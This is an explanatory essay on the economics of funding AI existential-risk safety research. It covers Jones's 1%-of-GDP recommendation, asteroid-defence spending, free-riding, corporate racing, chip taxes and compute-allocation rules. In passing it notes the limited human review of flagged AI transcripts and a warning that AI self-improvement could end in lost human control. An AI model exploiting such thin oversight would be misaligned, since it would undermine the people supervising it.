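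1% of US GDP is more than a thousand times actual spending only if the total spent is below $310 million. Spending outside companies may be that low, but Anthropic's compute alone puts the total well above it. With company spending included, 1% of GDP is more likely between 30 and 300 times actual spending.

The comparison also sets the whole world's spending against one country's GDP. Jones does not specify who should pay, and Chevalier suggests that the natural extension of his model is for each government to spend the same share of its own GDP. One per cent of world GDP is $1.2 trillion, which is 1,200 times what the world spends if that is $1 billion, 400 times if it is $3 billion and 120 times if it is $10 billion.

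All these ratios compare current spending with Jones's published recommendation. They do not establish that the world underspends by that much, because the corrected model recommends no spending for his baseline 1% risk. But they are large enough that the missing data hardly matter for judging his claim that the right number is "way bigger" than current spending. If 1% of GDP is right, current spending is far too low even by the highest estimate.

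### AI investment and climate spending

For scale, Lashkari cites AI investment, which was about 1% of US GDP in 2025. Jones was therefore in effect recommending that the country spend as much on making AI safe as on building it. In 2026, the four largest cloud-computing companies are on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. That equals 2.1% of US GDP, although some of the buildings and machines are abroad. Jones's 1% would now be a little under half of this investment, and $100 billion would be about 15% of it.

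The other comparison is climate change, on which the United States spends an estimated 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. At today's GDP that is $190 billion to $370 billion a year, about what Jones proposes for AI. So a country can spend this much on a slow, global danger that many voters doubt. But much climate spending buys things people want anyway, such as electricity and cars, and investors earn a return on it. Lashkari adds that climate trends are more predictable and the disasters more concrete. AI safety research has some commercial value too, but at $310 billion a year, the main reason to fund most of it would be to prevent a catastrophe.

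### What asteroid defence implies about the value of life

Asteroid defence offers a test of what governments will pay when extinction is possible and the benefit is global. Chevalier works backwards from the US budget to the value of life that would justify it:

1. In any year there is about a 1-in-700,000 chance of an asteroid that could end civilization, and a 1-in-20,000 chance of a smaller one that could destroy a city. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so its yearly risk from the two together is about 2.4 in a million.
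2. Over ten years the risk is 24 in a million. She guesses that US efforts have halved it, a reduction of 12 in a million, or 1.2 in 100,000.
3. Among 340 million Americans, that reduction saves about 4,100 lives on average.
4. The programme cost less than $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She rounds the total up generously to $3 billion, which works out at roughly $750,000 per life.

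Jones's benchmark for a life lost in ten years is $7.5 million. At that value, the same reduction in risk would have been worth about $31 billion, ten times what the country paid.

The estimate, which Chevalier calls a back-of-the-envelope guess, depends heavily on its assumptions. Step 3 treats a strike by a city-killer as if it killed every American. If it killed one million, it would add almost nothing to the average death toll, and the cost per life would rise to about $1.2 million. Chevalier also assumes that the risk has fallen permanently but counts only ten years of benefits. Counting fifty would cut the cost per life from $750,000 to $150,000, before any maintenance costs. Neither change brings the figure close to $7.5 million.

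Diminishing returns could explain why the implied value of life is only $750,000. That figure is an average over all the programme's spending, but a sensible government stops when the next dollar is no longer worth spending. At a $10 million VSL, another $3 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.9 in a million, a thirteenth of what the first $3 billion achieved. If the asteroids that are easy to find have already been found and the rest are very hard to find, stopping could be right even for a government that values lives at the full VSL. Chevalier's calculation assumes that every dollar buys the same amount of safety, which rules out this explanation, though she acknowledges that worse returns would raise the implied value of life.

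### Underspending or a lower value of life?

The asteroid budget may mean that the public cares less about dying in a shared catastrophe than the VSL implies, in which case Jones's formula overstates what people are willing to pay. It may instead mean that people do value this safety but the political system fails to deliver it.

The history of the programme favours the second reading. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, then left the search largely unfunded. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began only in 2015. Congress would have had little reason to set the target if it thought the lives were not worth the money. Chevalier also cites a 2023 Pew survey in which only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA, and 60% put it at the top of the agency's priorities. These answers are weaker evidence than wages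 because respondents didn't have to give anything up, but they do suggest that the public cares.

The evidence from wages also comes from people who know roughly what they are choosing. A roofer knows how dangerous a fall is and what a safer job pays. Few taxpayers know the asteroid budget, which is less than a dollar per American a year, and nobody asked them to weigh it against a known risk. The budget is therefore a poor measure of how much people value their lives. It is better evidence of what governments will do about a rare global danger, and it suggests that AI safety budgets will stay small.

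Running the calculation for AI would not reveal a value of life, because a small budget could reflect a low value of life, a low estimate of the risk, or doubt that the money would help. Asteroids are different because astronomers know roughly how often they hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA deliberately changed the path of one. In Jones's baseline, spending $100 billion on AI safety costs about $26 million per American life saved, so a government that shared his assumptions and used a $10 million VSL would not spend it.

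### Benefits that go to someone else

Chevalier points out that if American research prevents an AI catastrophe, every country survives, whether or not it paid. During the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home protected themselves first, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

The effect on incentives depends on how many people the payer cares about. Suppose each payer values a life at $10 million and ignores everyone outside their own group. (For the world as a whole, the table scales the value of life down with income.)

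| Who pays $1 billion | Fall in extinction risk that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| All countries together | 1 in 13 million |
| The United States | 1 in 3.4 million |
| A country of 5 million people, as rich as the US | 1 in 50,000 |
| A company acting for 5,000 employees | 1 in 50 |

A programme that cut the risk by 1 in a million for $1 billion would be well worth the money for the United States but not for the small country, and no company could justify the cost by the benefit to its staff. Free-riding is therefore only a partial excuse for the US government. Jones's model already leaves out benefits to foreigners, so the US spending implied by it would be worthwhile even if other countries paid nothing.

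Asteroid spending shows the same pattern. The European Space Agency spent about $400 million on Hera, a mission to inspect the asteroid that NASA struck. On Chevalier's generous estimate, the EU spends about half as much per person as the United States, in line with its lower incomes. Other countries spend almost nothing, although US and European spending also protects the billions of people who live in them. If that spending halves the risk of a collision that would kill everyone on Earth, it saves about 59,000 lives on average over ten years, at less than $60,000 each.

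Free riding could be a worse problem for AI than for asteroid defense, because other countries can add to the risk as well as leave others to reduce it. NASA's watching for asteroids doesn't make an impact more likely, but if the United States restricted AI development, another country could respond by speeding up its own, which would undo some of the safety gained. Chevalier thinks poorer countries have the most reason to do this, since extra income is worth more to them.

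### Companies in a race

Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies can either race or slow down for safety. Each slowdown makes the world safer, which is worth $3 billion to each company. If both slow down, each loses $2 billion because its products arrive late. If only one slows down, it loses $10 billion of business to the other. The table shows what one company gains in each case, compared with both racing.

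| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | $4 billion | −$7 billion |
| Company races | $13 billion | $0 |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. Yet both would gain $4 billion if they could commit to slowing down together, and the rest of the world would gain far more. Jones adds that each company may think it is more careful than its rivals. Staying ahead would then look like a contribution to safety, which makes the race harder to stop.

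Anthropic's conduct fits this account. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026) states that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. It had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, so a lack of cash does not explain the 6%. But he reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. He also thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. It may understate what Anthropic would do for safety because it is written for investors, but those investors are also part of the pressure on the company.

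Governments face a similar dilemma, and many Americans fear that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. Parrack (2026) disputes this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He puts the US advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and regards it as more important than a lead of a few months in research. As AI systems do more of the work, more compute means more AI researchers and more AI workers throughout the economy. If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat and still keep its lead, and competition with China explains less of the spending gap than politicians suppose.

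### What voters can see

Even a government that wanted to do the right thing would get little guidance from voters. Chevalier doubts that the public can tell whether a budget is large enough when the size of the risk is itself a matter of opinion. Experience will not help much, because a programme that lowers the risk over ten years from 1% to 0.9% prevents a catastrophe in only one case out of a thousand. In 990 others, the catastrophe would not have happened even without the programme. Voters then see a large bill and no disaster, so a politician who cancels the programme will almost certainly look prudent.

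Small budgets therefore do not need a public that is indifferent to extinction. It is enough that nobody loses an election over them.

### A tax on AI chips

In his 2025 paper, Jones asks whether a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, should fund safety research. Such a tax would weaken two of the causes of underspending. All companies in the country would pay it, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by contributing, and the industry that creates the risk would bear the cost first.

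A tax on AI chips would need a high rate to raise the sums Jones has in mind. If chips account for half of the $650 billion that the largest cloud companies are spending on AI infrastructure, a 1% tax would raise $3.3 billion a year, perhaps as much as the whole world now spends on reducing AI existential risk. Raising $100 billion would take a rate of about 31%, and $310 billion about 95%. The actual rates would have to be higher, because companies would buy fewer taxed chips or build their data centres abroad. Buying fewer chips would also slow AI development, which someone worried about extinction might consider another benefit.

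Gan recommends taking compute from capability research alone, but a flat chip tax also makes serving customers and doing safety research more expensive. He also cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk, because a developer who sees no danger will pay the tax and keep building stronger models.

Rules about how companies use their compute would be more precise. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. For a company with Anthropic's compute bill, those seven percentage points are worth about $1.6 billion a year. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from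 January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year, which they consider too little on its own.

Enforcing such a rule requires companies to account for compute by type of work, which they do not yet do. Anthropic, for example, plans its compute as a single pool. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes, as a first step, that companies regularly report how much compute goes to capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. This would also help with the prisoner's dilemma, because verifying that a rival has paused requires knowing how it uses its compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

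For cooperation between countries, Jones looks to the treaties and institutions that have so far kept nuclear weapons under control. Chevalier points to a more modest precedent, asteroid defence, where American scientists joined the European mission that is checking NASA's results. She considers it a priority for future research to work out who would make governments pay, since the amounts Jones proposes require far more political will than asteroid defence did.

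### Could the field use the money?

A shortage of trained researchers would limit how quickly a safety budget could grow, but spending on compute can grow faster than universities can train people. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose by more than $4 billion within a year. Still, $100 billion is about four and a half times the company's yearly compute bill at the mid-2026 rate. Companies order most of their compute years ahead, and Anthropic has told investors that demand usually exceeds the compute it has. A sudden safety budget of that size would mostly push up prices or take chips away from other uses. If it took them from capability research, that would itself reduce the risk.

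AI agents may also ease the shortage of people. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If agents become as useful for safety research, a funder could buy research by paying for compute, without waiting for more scientists to be trained. The same agents would also speed up capability research, and people would still have to check their work. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

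These limits do not explain today's budgets well. Raising the share of Anthropic's research compute that goes to safety from 6% to 12% would cost the company at most about $1 billion a year, and it already owns or rents the machines.
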